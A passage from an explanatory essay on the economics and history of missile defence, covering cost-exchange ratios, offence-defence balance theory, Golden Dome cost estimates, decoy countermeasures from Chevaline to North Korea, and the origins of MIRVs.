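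The light shield could also protect American missiles in their silos, which is easier than protecting cities because the country needs only enough surviving missiles to retaliate, even if most of the silos are lost. McNamara considered a Soviet threat greater than his intelligence agencies expected, with several accurate warheads on each large missile. In that case, only 90 of the Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based force, would have survived an attack in 1974. The shield would have raised the number to 280. If the Soviet Union had attacked the radars first, the number might have fallen to 190, still about twice as many as with no defence. The additions to protect the silos accounted for about $660 million of the total cost.

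An attacker has to destroy nearly every silo to eliminate the other side's deterrent, but needs to reach only some of the cities to kill millions of people. The cost ratio therefore depends as much on what the defender must achieve as on what the attacker must achieve.

### Can anyone measure the offence-defence balance?

Political scientists study a wider version of this question, the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, given technology and geography. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) did much to create interest in it by examining why states that want only to be safe still frighten one another. The security dilemma is that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less secure.

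One of Jervis's examples is a British army memorandum of 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author reckoned that if Britain and Russia both built one, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a lot of money to be no better off. He recommended building anyway, because it would be worse if only Russia did. Jervis points out that the author never considered that neither side might build. McNamara did consider it, and asked Johnson to open talks with Moscow on limiting missile defences.

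Jervis thought states cooperate more easily when defence is easier than attack, or when neither side can protect itself and each deters the other. Missile defence is awkward because it moves a country away from mutual deterrence without necessarily making defence easier than attack.

Critics of offence-defence theory complained that the balance had no agreed definition and could not be measured. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) answered both complaints by defining the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. This is close to a cost-exchange ratio for land war, and a planning staff can work on it by estimating the forces the attacker would need and then pricing them.

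McNamara's staff did much the same for missiles, which suggests that the measurement is possible, but they had to produce five answers. The most important input was what Soviet leaders would regard as enough, and engineering data could not have supplied it. The critics are right that a conflict has no single balance to measure. An analyst can still estimate the balance for a stated objective and check whether the conclusion holds for a different one.

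Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, build the objective into the definition. Let A be what the attacker invests and D what the defender invests. A function F(A, D), called a contest success function, gives the success the attacker can expect. For a required level of success S*, their measure is

R = D / (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*)

A larger R means an easier attack. R is the inverse of the cost-exchange ratio, except that it includes everything the attacker invests, while McNamara counted only the extra spending that the shield provoked. Allowing for this difference, his table gives R for five values of S*, ranging from 4 when the attacker needs 22 million deaths to 0.6 when the attacker needs 66 million.

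*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They fare worst when the offensive advantage is intermediate, because deterring an attack then takes a lot of weapons and any war is large. When attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper, so outcomes do not get steadily worse as R rises. The model is not about missile defence, but it suggests that a nearly even contest can cost the two sides more than a lopsided one.

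### What happens when both sides spend more

R depends on D, so it can change as the contest grows even if the technology stays the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a country building a wall along its border. Half a wall is almost useless because the attacker can walk around it, but a whole wall may be very hard to pass. Doubling the defender's budget to complete the wall therefore much more than doubles the protection.

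They find a similar pattern in the search for software flaws. An attacker wants flaws that the defender has not found, known as zero days. Suppose a system has N flaws and each side finds them at random, the attacker finding A and the defender D. The attacker can then expect

A × (N − D) / N

zero days. With ten flaws in the system, the attacker gets 1.6 if each side finds two, 2.5 if each finds five, 1.6 again if each finds eight, and none if each finds all ten. Equal increases in effort help the attacker at first and the defender later, when the defender is running out of gaps to close.

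Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defenders ever reach the later stage. They consider a warship defending itself with interceptors, spread evenly over the incoming missiles. Each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its missile, and each missile that gets through has a probability Q of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If both sides double their missiles, the exponent stays the same and the number of hits doubles. The defender would have to launch enough interceptors to block every path to the ship to avoid this, but the interceptors would get in each other's way long before then.

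The formula also shows what happens to an attacker who needs a fixed number of hits. Suppose the attacker needs ten, each interceptor works half the time, and every missile that gets through hits. (These numbers are invented, and so is the defender's willingness to keep buying.)

| Interceptors | Missiles needed for ten hits | Extra missiles per added interceptor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – |
| 20 | 20 | 0.50 |
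| 80 | 40 | 0.33 |
| 240 | 80 | 0.25 |
| 640 | 160 | 0.20 |

At first the attacker has to add one missile to offset every two interceptors, but by the end one missile offsets five. Each added missile is another target and also draws interceptors away from the other missiles, which matters more when there are more interceptors.

The 1966 figures are consistent with this if one counts interceptors instead of dollars, even though the extension of Nike-X burdened the attacker more per dollar than the basic shield did. The 25-city shield had 2,300 interceptors and would have drawn 200 Soviet missiles, or 87 for every thousand interceptors. The extension had 6,200 and would have drawn 450, or 73 for every thousand. Each added interceptor did slightly less, as the model predicts, but it cost about a third as much. A defender can therefore burden the attacker more per dollar even as each added interceptor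 does less, provided that the price of interceptors falls faster than their effect.

The warship model covers a single exchange in which both sides fire everything they have. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that more rounds would not usually change the pattern, but say they have not explored this in depth. The model also does not let either side improve its equipment between exchanges, as attackers and defenders do in a cycle of defence and evasion.

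### The price of Golden Dome

When President Trump announced the details of Golden Dome in 2025, the White House put its cost at $175 billion. A year later, the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) that building a shield broadly in line with the president's order and running it for 20 years would cost about $1.2 trillion. CBO described this as "one illustrative approach" and not an estimate of a specific proposal from the administration (Hussein, 2026). Congress had approved about $24 billion by then, according to KTVU's *Trump's Golden Dome would cost over $1 trillion, CBO projects* (2026).

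Most of the money would go on interceptors in space, meant to hit missiles in the few minutes after launch. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports that CBO assumed 7,800 satellites at $22 million each, or $172 billion in total, which is nearly the whole White House figure. The satellites have to orbit low enough to reach a rising missile in time, and at that height the thin air drags them down, so each lasts about five years. The United States would have to replace almost 1,600 a year to keep the number constant, at an annual cost of about $34 billion. Over 20 years the space layer would cost about $720 billion.

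For that price it could engage ten targets at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. The satellites circle the Earth in low orbit, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far from a given launch site to help. An attacker who launched eleven missiles together could expect at least one to get past this layer, and the shield's other layers would have to stop it.

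On these figures, the space layer costs $72 billion for each missile it can engage at once. If its cost grew in proportion to the size of the salvo, the United States would have to spend another $72 billion for every missile an opponent added. If that missile cost the opponent $1 billion over the same 20 years, which is a deliberately high guess, the marginal ratio would be roughly 0.014. The space layer would have to become 72 times cheaper to bring the ratio up to 1.

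The true ratio for the whole shield should be better for the defender than this, because the other layers would stop some missiles more cheaply and an opponent may be unable to launch everything at once. But those corrections would have to be enormous to change the result against a country that can build more missiles. CBO concluded that the system could not "fully counter a large attack" by Russia or China, as Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026) reported.

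The cost ratio matters much less against a state that has fewer than ten missiles and little prospect of building more. McNamara expected China to be in roughly this position in the early 1970s. The United States could spend many times more than such a state and still get the protection it wanted, as long as the state's arsenal stayed small.

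## How can a missile defence be evaded, and how hard is it?

The invented state with 100 missiles could buy decoys that worked very well. Experts disagree about how easily a real state could build decoys that good. The difficulty depends partly on when the defence tries to intercept the missile, since a countermeasure that works in space may be useless a few minutes earlier or later.

### Boost, midcourse and terminal flight

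In the boost phase, an ICBM's engines burn for three to five minutes after launch. In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space, for 20 to 30 minutes on a flight from North Korea to the continental United States. In the terminal phase, it re-enters the atmosphere, about 100 km up, and reaches its target roughly a minute later.

Intercepting a missile in its boost phase is attractive because the exhaust is bright and the missile has not yet released its warheads or decoys, so a single hit disposes of them all. But the defence has little time to act. The American Physical Society calculates that an interceptor fired from land, sea or air would typically have to start within about 500 km of the interception point and leave less than a minute after sensors detected the launch. Interceptors in orbit don't need bases near the enemy, but a defence that relies on them, such as Golden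 Dome, needs a great many interceptors.

The attacker's best reply is to use missiles that burn out faster, which leaves the defence even less time. North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for an estimated 289 seconds and its solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 for only about 170. By the American Physical Society's figures, the United States would need at least 400 interceptors in orbit to stop one Hwasong-15, even in principle, and at least 1,600 to stop one Hwasong-18. For ten missiles launched together, it would need about 4,000 and 16,000. Switching to solid fuel therefore quadruples the number of interceptors needed. North Korea has other reasons to want solid fuel, which makes missiles easier to hide and quicker to launch, so it may have gained this form of evasion with almost no extra effort.

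In midcourse the defence has much more time, but light decoys become useful. Air slows an object of mass m at a rate of

ρv²CA / 2m

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the object's speed, A is the area it presents to the air and C is a number that depends on its shape. Suppose a balloon has the same size and shape as a warhead but a hundredth of the mass. At the same speed in air, drag slows the balloon 100 times as strongly. In space ρ is practically zero, so drag slows neither of them, and gravity pulls both along the same path. If the missile releases them together, they travel together until they reach the atmosphere.

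The atmosphere then separates light decoys from warheads, but only in about the last ten seconds before the warhead explodes, according to the American Physical Society. An interceptor that waits for this, as Sprint was meant to, can protect only a limited area, so the attacker can strike outside that area or overload the defence. The attacker can also build warheads that manoeuvre as they fall, or decoys with enough mass and heat shielding to re-enter convincingly. Heavy decoys take up weight that the missile could have used for warheads.

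### The discrimination problem

Even if the attacker uses no decoys, the warhead travels through space with the spent final stage, scraps of insulation and other pieces of the booster. Engineers call the whole collection the threat cloud, and the defender has to find the warhead in it.

The attacker can add to the cloud in several ways. *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, an October 2025 history from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, distinguishes two principles for decoys. Imitation makes a false warhead look like a real one, which requires a good copy. Antisimulation makes the real warhead look like a decoy, for instance by hiding it in a balloon among empty balloons. The balloons only need to resemble each other. An attacker can also release crude copies in large numbers, which one source in the CSIS history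 called "fairly elegant garbage". Chaff and jammers hide objects from radar without imitating anything.

Defenders have long worried about this. In 1989 a panel of the Army Science Board, which advises the US Army, noted that the first version of President Reagan's shield would rely on "hoped-for detectable differences" in the objects' emissions, shapes and motions.

Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), the system that now protects the continental United States, has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each carries a kill vehicle, a small craft that steers into its target and destroys it by collision. The kill vehicle's infrared sensor detects objects as points about a minute before impact and cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds. According to the American Physical Society, the operators would fire four or five interceptors at each object they could not identify.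 At that rate, the 44 interceptors would cover at most 11 objects, so one missile carrying a single warhead and ten convincing balloon decoys would use them all.

Extra shots help only if the interceptors fail for different reasons. If each has an even chance of hitting the warhead, independently of the others, four will destroy it 94% of the time. If all four home in on the same decoy balloon, the warhead will get through. The United States plans a new interceptor with several kill vehicles, which would let the defence cover more objects but would not help it identify the warhead.

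### The case that evasion is easy

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Countermeasures* (2000) concluded that the missile shield the United States was then planning would be ineffective even against limited attacks by emerging missile states. The study's panel of eleven physicists and engineers assumed that a country able to build a long-range missile could also build similarly sophisticated countermeasures, and they analysed three that they thought any such country could manage. The Union of Concerned Scientists also cited a 1999 American intelligence estimate that emerging missile states would have countermeasures available.

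A quarter of a century later, the American Physical Society's panel reached much the same view. It wrote that the physics and engineering "are well established, and effective countermeasures are likely to be widely available". It also cited the 1999 estimate's judgement that Russia and China would probably be willing to sell the technology.

The two studies are not fully independent. The later panel cites the earlier study as its authority on balloon decoys, and panel member Steve Fetter helped write that study. Both studies also rely on the same intelligence estimate. This doesn't make them wrong, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

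A bigger weakness is that they are based on what a state could build. The American Physical Society says that North Korea had not demonstrated its more advanced countermeasures in tests of long-range missiles. In June 2024, North Korea claimed to have tested a missile with three separately guided warheads and a decoy, but South Korean video suggested that the test had probably failed.

A member of the 2000 panel had already answered this objection in the Nautilus Institute's *Countermeasures to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System*. Because a country may develop countermeasures in secret, an analyst has to judge what it is capable of making. That is sensible advice for anyone deciding whether to rely on a shield, but it also means that years without a visible decoy are very weak evidence against the theory, and it doesn't show how often a first attempt at a decoy works.

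### What happened when states built them

The American record suggests that first attempts often fail. The Pentagon's main development programme, Advanced Ballistic Reentry Systems, had spent more than $1.9 billion by 1978, or $9.4 billion in 2024 dollars, according to CSIS. That figure covers decoys as well as re-entry vehicles, the shells that carry warheads down through the atmosphere. It leaves out some other American spending on getting past defences, since McNamara's figure of $1.2 billion by late 1966 evidently included work outside the programme.

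Progress was also slow. Late in 1965 the Secretary of Defense ordered an urgent effort to develop countermeasures, but in 1967 only the Titan II missiles had dedicated ones. Even with chaff, a seemingly simple device, the first dispenser for the Minuteman "did not fully screen the reentry body" in tests. The equipment was also bulky and could roughly triple the weight of a missile's payload. The Air Force bought only 150 of those dispensers, and its engineers came to prefer using the weight for additional real warheads.

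The Soviet Union began three countermeasure projects in the late 1950s: Willow (inflatable decoys), Cactus (a way of shrinking the warhead's radar echo) and Mole (a jammer). In 1961 engineers flew all three against an experimental defence at Sary Shagan, a Soviet test range. The defenders picked out the inflatable decoys and intercepted the missile, Cactus did not open in flight, and the defenders defeated the jammer by changing the radar's pulses. This account comes from Grigory Kisunko, who designed the defence and had good reason to remember its performance favourably. The institute that made the countermeasures describes a different series of twelve flights and says that a state commission thought highly of the results in 1963. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles were entering service with countermeasures.

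Britain's experience was probably the most painful. It had four submarines, each with 16 American-made Polaris missiles, and it wanted to be able to destroy Moscow without American help, a requirement officials called the Moscow criterion. According to the historian Helen Parr's review of research on the programme, Michael Quinlan, a senior defence official, argued in 1977 that if Britain gave up on defeating Moscow's defence, it would concede a sanctuary of tens of thousands of square miles around the city.

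Britain rebuilt the front end of its missiles in an upgrade later named Chevaline, which removed one of the three warheads on each missile to make room for decoys. Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Bomber Will Not Always Get Through* (2025), a pseudonymous blog post that quotes British defence files, says that Soviet radars would have detected about 551 apparently identical objects from one submarine. It also reproduces official 1975 estimates of how many warheads would reach Moscow.

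| Interceptors defending Moscow | Chevaline, one submarine | Chevaline, two submarines |
|---|---|---|
| 64, all working above the atmosphere | 12 | 39 |
| 100, all working above the atmosphere | 1 | 34 |
| 64 above the atmosphere and 36 within it | 0 | 17 |

The estimate for the old Polaris missile was zero in every case. The blog also gives zero for Polaris against no defences at all, which can't be right, so its figures should be read with some caution. The first row describes the defence that existed in 1975. The interceptors meant to work within the atmosphere were hypothetical, and British analysts assumed they would be as good as American ones.

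On these figures, Chevaline turned a useless force into a useful one. But the Soviet Union could have undone most of that gain against a single submarine by adding 36 interceptors, which the ABM Treaty allowed. The bottom two rows both have 100 interceptors, but having 36 of them intercept in the atmosphere instead of in space halves the number of warheads that get through from two submarines, presumably because the air has removed the lighter decoys by then.

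Chevaline was slow and expensive to develop. *Britain and the Chevaline Project* (Stoddart and Baylis, 2003) traces it to the late 1960s and describes how four governments kept it secret, even from many cabinet members. It entered service in summer 1982, according to Hansard (1983), the British parliamentary record. Thin Pinstriped Line concludes that for at least ten years Britain could not have met its own standard against Moscow.

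A defence minister told the House of Lords that the government's cost estimate for the project had risen from £240 million in 1974 to about £1,000 million by January 1982 (Hansard, 1982). He blamed inflation and the difficulty of working at the frontiers of technology. The two figures are in different prices, because the later one combined money already spent with forecasts at 1980 price levels, so the real increase was less than fourfold. Even so, ministers discussed cancelling the project in 1978. The government later cited the "financial and operational penalties" of a uniquely British system when it explained why it was buying the American Trident missile (Hansard, 1982).

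Evasion can be difficult and still make economic sense, though. The Pentagon's main programme had spent $1.9 billion by 1978, less than a fifth of the price of McNamara's 25-city shield, even before allowing for 1970s inflation. That figure leaves out the cost of fitting the devices to missiles, but a superpower that could afford a shield could certainly afford to work on ways past one. It is less obvious whether a poorer country could.

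### Testing against a defence that belongs to the enemy

A missile designer, unlike a spammer, cannot test a decoy on the enemy's defence. CSIS makes a good case that this validation problem cost more than the devices themselves.

An attacker can badly misjudge the defence it has to evade. The US Navy's first package of countermeasures for its Polaris missiles took nearly three years to deliver and was useless against Galosh, the interceptor system around Moscow. It might have worked perfectly against the defence the Navy had imagined, but the engineers had cut the chaff and tuned the jammers for the wrong radar frequencies. The decoys were too small for Galosh's low-frequency radars to detect, so they could not have worked. The spacing between the real warheads was also wrong for surviving the blast of the large Soviet interceptors.

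The remedy was to imitate the enemy's defence as closely as possible. The United States spent millions of dollars on radars at Kwajalein Atoll, in the Pacific, meant to reproduce Soviet capabilities. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built facilities to mimic American ones. By 1991 a flight test could cost as much as $100 million, according to CSIS. Britain also had some luck when Anatoly Fedoseyev, a Soviet designer of radar components, defected at the Paris Air Show in 1971. According to an intelligence report quoted by Thin Pinstriped Line, his information was "a considerable help" in estimating the performance of one of Moscow's radars.

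Small states are unlikely to have a copy of the American defence to practise on. A 2012 report by the US National Academies, quoted by CSIS, says that the United States might observe an opponent's flight tests and learn how to defeat the countermeasures. A decoy that works may also stop working within a year, because the defender can quickly and secretly change the software that sorts warheads from decoys, while designing and checking a new decoy can take years.

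The American Physical Society accepts that decoys made to look like warheads might need flight tests, but thinks ground tests could be adequate for balloons that enclose the warhead. Nobody would observe those tests, so they would not give the design away. But a state could not learn from them what American sensors can detect, or what they will be able to detect after the next software update.

The defender also has trouble testing its system, because the United States cannot practise against real North Korean missiles. GMD hit its target in 11 of 20 intercept tests from 1999 to 2024, and each test cost $200 million to $300 million. When the tests included decoys, the organisers made them much brighter or much dimmer than the target and gave the interceptor advance data on what it would encounter. As of 2021, no test had included complex countermeasures. The Pentagon's testing office credits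 GMD with the ability to stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures, but neither side can be sure how a real attack would go.

### How sure does the attacker have to be?

The two camps are partly answering different questions. The American Physical Society asks whether the United States can rely on its shield, while CSIS asks whether an attacker can rely on its decoys, and the answer to both may be no. Both quote the 2012 National Academies report in support, because it found that the defender cannot avoid having to tell warheads from decoys in midcourse, and that the attacker would find it hard to be confident in its decoys.

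Suppose a state has ten missiles and doesn't know whether its decoys work. If they do, each missile has a 70% chance of getting through, and if they don't, each has a 10% chance. The state thinks both cases equally likely. (The figures are invented.)

| Warheads that must arrive | Chance if the decoys work | Chance if they don't | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | Over 99% | 65% | 83% |
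| At least 5 | 95% | 0.2% | 48% |

A state that needs five warheads to get through depends almost entirely on its decoys, so it has good reason to pay for years of testing. If it needs only one, it has a fair chance even with useless decoys and may decide that testing isn't worth the expense.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain wanted to be nearly certain of destroying a great deal, and in their case the CSIS history is convincing. American planners never trusted their penetration aids enough to reduce the number of missiles. In 1969 the Air Force judged that sending only real warheads was the "least risky approach" against a sophisticated defence.

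The argument that evasion is easy enough looks stronger for North Korea. North Korea wants to deter an attack on its government, and an American president considering one has to worry about losing even a single city. Its decoys therefore only have to leave American leaders unsure, even if they wouldn't satisfy North Korean engineers. The test record of GMD gives those leaders little reason for confidence. The decoys stop deterring an attack if that doubt goes away. British officials warned ministers in the 1970s that if they cancelled Chevaline, Soviet analysts would be able to work out that Polaris could no longer get through.

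The Cold War cases may also exaggerate how hard it is to evade a modern shield. The interceptors around Moscow carried nuclear warheads, which could destroy a target without hitting it, so an attacker had to contend with blast as well as radar. A GMD kill vehicle has to select one object and collide with it, so a convincing decoy balloon is more useful to the attacker. But sensors and computers have improved greatly since the Cold War, and American-built defences in Ukraine have intercepted Russian missiles carrying countermeasures, although those were not ICBMs.

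A state's requirement for how much damage it must be able to inflict isn't always fixed either. In *Unacceptable Damage*, a campaigner's study of British nuclear planning, Ainslie (2013) finds that officials at times had two or more standards for how much was enough. In his account, the wish for a particular weapon influenced the choice of standard. If destroying Soviet cities other than Moscow would have been enough, Britain might not have needed Chevaline.

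A state that has not yet built long-range missiles is more like an attacker motivated by profit, because it can still decide that the missiles aren't worth the money. In 1992 British officials considered an American plan for a shield against up to 200 missiles. They thought small hostile states would see little point in buying missiles that the shield could easily shoot down. They also noted that such a state might smuggle a bomb in.

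## Did Cold War missile defences cause the spread of multiple warheads?

American planners never trusted decoys enough to depend on them, so in the 1960s they turned to more real warheads, which no sensor could expose as fakes. The history of MIRVs is usually told as a simple case of action and reaction, in which the Soviet Union built a missile defence, the United States put several warheads on each missile to get past it, and the Soviet Union then did the same. Events did happen in roughly that order, but the Americans had other reasons to want MIRVs, and the defence that worried them most turned out not to be a missile defence.

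### Galosh and Tallinn

In April 1960 an American U-2 spy plane photographed two very large radars at the Sary Shagan test range. Manteuffel's *An enigma behind the curtain* uses declassified intelligence reports to trace what followed. In 1961 the United States detected three probable missile-defence sites under construction around Leningrad, but the work soon stopped. In July 1964 satellite pictures showed a new kind of launch site near Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia, and a similar one near Cherepovets, between Leningrad and Moscow. Neither site had any missiles yet, so analysts could not tell whether they were meant to shoot down aircraft or warheads. That November the Soviet Union paraded a large new interceptor, which the Americans called Galosh, through Moscow. The announcer said it could hit ballistic missiles at great distances.

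Galosh defended Moscow and was easy to overload. The Soviet Union planned 128 interceptors and built 64, while by 1966 the United States had more than 800 Minuteman missiles on land and about 650 Polaris missiles at sea. The Tallinn system was far bigger. It eventually had 18 to 30 launchers at each of more than 100 sites, or at least 1,800 in all. If its missiles could stop even a few warheads each time they were used, the American deterrent was at some risk.

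The American intelligence agencies argued about the Tallinn system for years. In November 1965 the CIA thought the system had little or no ability to stop missiles, but the intelligence chiefs of the Army, the Air Force and the Pentagon thought its purpose was more likely missile defence. In February 1966 CIA analysts saw what looked like a wingless missile with a cluster of boosters, which would have been far more powerful than an anti-aircraft missile needs to be. By August 1967 they had decided that a shadow had misled them. The missile had wings, which only work in the atmosphere. The system's radars were developed from older anti-aircraft types, and none of the sites had anywhere to store the nuclear warheads that analysts thought an interceptor would need.

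A CIA officer pointed out at the time that the armed services' views on Tallinn matched their interests rather well. The Air Force wanted Minuteman III and had the job of getting missiles through, and its intelligence chief believed Tallinn could protect wide areas against missiles. The Army, which would have run an American shield, also thought some of the sites could intercept missiles. The Navy's submarines could fire from directions Tallinn did not cover, and its intelligence chief considered the threat negligible. The Army and the Air Force weakened their objections year by year and dropped them in 1971.

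Tallinn was an anti-aircraft missile, the S-200, which NATO calls the SA-5. Manteuffel suggests that Soviet designers may have started it to shoot down the B-70, a fast, high-flying American bomber that the United States later cancelled and never put into service. If he is right, the United States was preparing to penetrate a supposed missile defence that the Soviet Union had begun in response to an American bomber.

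### From decoys to real warheads

Time's *Busload of Megatons* reports that some Polaris missiles already carried three warheads, but these were unguided and fell in a cluster. A missile with MIRVs carries its warheads on a small final stage, called a bus, which changes course between releases so that each warhead can go to a different target. The bus can also send them all to the same place to exhaust the interceptors there, which requires no knowledge of the enemy's sensors.

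Many American officers had been wary of MIRVs because they looked like an excuse to buy fewer missiles. A country that needs 200 warheads can put one on each of 200 missiles or ten on each of 20. A Soviet strike that destroys 15 missiles takes away 15 warheads in the first case and 150 in the second. But if the country needs more warheads to exhaust a missile defence, it can keep all 200 missiles and put ten warheads on each, so the officers' objection no longer applies.

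In November 1964, four months after the satellite found Tallinn, the Pentagon decided to develop MIRVs for both Minuteman and the Navy's next missile, which became Poseidon. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, then studied in a project called Pen-X how to get missiles past defences. Because Pen-X came after the decision, it could have strengthened the case for MIRVs but could not have started the programme. In 1966 the Pentagon decided to enlarge Minuteman's third stage so that the missile could lift several warheads, according to the National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)*. MIRVs were first flight-tested in August 1968. The enlarged Minuteman, called Minuteman III, entered service in 1970 and Poseidon in 1971.

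### Was missile defence the reason?

Manteuffel thinks that the discovery of Tallinn jump-started the MIRV programme, and the dates fit. Two senior Pentagon officials gave Congress a different account. In 1968 John Foster, the head of research, said that planners had thought of MIRVs in 1961 and 1962, when they found that they had more Soviet targets than Minuteman missiles, and saw only later that MIRVs would work equally well against missile defences. In March 1969 Melvin Laird, the new Secretary of Defense, said that MIRV "was not related to Galosh", because Congress had been funding it since before anyone knew that Galosh existed. Leitenberg's *The Origin of MIRV* treats these statements as very strong evidence that the wish to hit more targets drove the programme.

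Laird's argument is weaker than it looks, because the United States had known about the radars at Sary Shagan since 1960, four years before Galosh first appeared in public. According to CSIS, the Air Force's work on penetration aids sped up in 1961, alongside new intelligence estimates of Soviet missile defence. The money Congress spent before it knew of Galosh could therefore have been a response to a defence that planners expected. Foster and Laird may also have had a motive for playing down the connection. If the only purpose of MIRVs was to beat missile defences, an agreement to limit those defences would have left the Pentagon with no reason to deploy MIRVs.

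The Navy's missile, Poseidon, seems to have begun as an answer to defences. Leitenberg quotes Harvey Sapolsky's history of the Polaris programme. Sapolsky found that in November 1963, eight months before the satellite found Tallinn, the Navy received permission to define a successor to Polaris that would be better at reaching defended cities and industry. A contractor proposed MIRVs the following summer. In November 1964 the Pentagon told the Navy to include them, together with better guidance that might let the missile attack hardened military targets such as silos. For Poseidon, then, the aim of getting past defences came before the aim of hitting military targets, the reverse of the order Foster described for Minuteman.

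Ted Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* (1975), a detailed study of the decision, finds several motives, including covering more targets with each missile and finding a cheaper alternative to more silos. McNamara had his own reasons for wanting MIRVs, which helped him argue that missile defence was futile and let him refuse the Joint Chiefs of Staff more missiles while still covering more targets. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the government on weapons, recalled that McNamara wanted them in case the Soviet Union built a missile defence that could tell decoys from warheads, whereas the military simply wanted more warheads. Leitenberg thinks even this account is too simple, since the Joint Chiefs had at first preferred a single large warhead and civilian officials reportedly had to persuade them to change their minds.

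Herbert York, who had held Foster's post under Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy, went further and concluded in 1972 that the United States would have had MIRVs by about 1970 almost whatever anyone had decided. Several lines of technology were leading there, he argued, and several of the arguments for deployment were probably sufficient by themselves. One of those lines was a rocket stage that could put several satellites into different orbits. Leitenberg objects that the Soviet Union had shown a similar ability in its early Venus probes but did not build MIRVs at that time, so the technology alone was not enough to produce the weapon.

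York's point about sufficient arguments is harder to dismiss. If the long list of targets was enough to justify MIRVs, the United States would probably have built them even if the Soviet Union had never defended Moscow. Missile defence may then have affected only when it built them and how many. The date of the decision and the officers' change of heart suggest that missile defence did lead the United States to build them sooner.

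The defence of Moscow does less to explain the number of warheads. The Air Force replaced 550 single-warhead Minuteman missiles with Minuteman IIIs, which carried three each. This added 1,100 warheads, or about 17 for every interceptor around Moscow, and Poseidon added thousands more. Even a very hawkish Senate subcommittee report of 1968 accepted that the United States could beat Galosh without MIRVs. A force of that size made sense only if Tallinn was a missile defence or if the Pentagon wanted to hit very many targets. By the first flight test, the CIA had been saying for a year that Tallinn was purely an anti-aircraft system, but the programme continued. *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study*, a top-secret 1969 memorandum, records one officer's view that the United States had already built or planned enough to overwhelm a far larger missile defence than its intelligence agencies expected.

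### Wohlstetter's 51 predictions

MIRVs were part of a wider argument about whether the United States and the Soviet Union were in an arms race. According to the standard account, American planners invariably overestimated Soviet forces, built too much in response and so provoked the Soviet Union to build more. Wohlstetter tested the claim about overestimation in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974).

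He collected every long-term prediction of Soviet missile and bomber numbers from the Secretary of Defense's annual statements to Congress between 1962 and 1972. He left out short-term forecasts that did little more than count launchers already under construction. That gave him 51 predictions, most with a high and a low figure, which he compared with what the Soviet Union had deployed by the date in question. He preferred these statements to intelligence estimates because they gave precise numbers and because the Secretary used them to justify American programmes.

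| Soviet weapon | Predictions | Middle of range too high | Top of range too high | Average middle prediction, as a share of the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 3 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 2 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 77% |
| All | 51 | 2 | 9 | – |

The forecasts look even worse if we exclude the launchers the Americans could already see. The Soviet Union added about three times as many ICBMs as the middle forecasts implied, and about twice as many submarine-launched missiles. In January 1968, for instance, the Secretary reported that Soviet ICBM launchers had grown from 340 to 720 in a year and predicted that growth would slow, but the forecast was far too low.

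Wohlstetter blamed an overreaction to an earlier mistake. Around 1960 the United States had expected a Soviet lead in ICBMs that never appeared, and the embarrassment encouraged officials to underestimate the Soviet missile force. Many also assumed that the Soviet Union wanted only enough missiles to destroy some American cities.

He had certainly refuted the claim that American officials always overestimated Soviet forces. But the 51 predictions aren't independent. Two Secretaries made them, often about the same weapons a year apart, so one persistent misjudgement could account for most of the errors. All 51 are also about missiles and bombers, not the missile defences an attacker has to evade. The Americans did overestimate those defences. Some of them mistook the Tallinn system for a missile defence, and McNamara assumed that the Moscow system would spread across the country. A country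 can underestimate an enemy's missiles and still build too many warheads because it overestimates the enemy's interceptors.

Wohlstetter had another objection, which doesn't depend on the forecasts. Overestimating a threat need not lead to a bigger reply, because a large enough threat can make replying look hopeless. McNamara had rejected a thick American shield for that reason.

### What Warnke and the historians replied

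Paul Warnke, a Pentagon official under President Johnson, answered Wohlstetter in 1975 with "Apes on a Treadmill". He did not dispute Wohlstetter's figures, according to his grandson Paul S. Warnke (2019) in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*. The elder Warnke thought it senseless to compete for a nuclear lead that nobody could use, and he described the superpowers as copying each other. In his account, the United States had answered the Soviet missile defence with one of its own and with MIRVs, and now the Soviet Union was doing the same. He wanted the United States to suspend many of its new programmes and to go further if Moscow held back too.

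Wohlstetter counted forces and money, while Warnke looked at which weapons appeared after which. Two countries can keep copying each other's newest weapons while both spend less every year, so Warnke's description can be right even if Wohlstetter's numbers are too. But a sequence of similar weapons doesn't prove that one caused the next, and Greenwood's list of motives is a reason to doubt that it did.

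Ernest May, John Steinbruner, Thomas Wolfe and Alfred Goldberg took a middle position in the history of the competition that they completed for the Pentagon in 1981. They denied that either country developed its forces "only in direct immediate reaction" to the other and instead found "complex patterns of mutual influence". They were equally dismissive of the idea that the Soviet Union was carrying out a fixed design.

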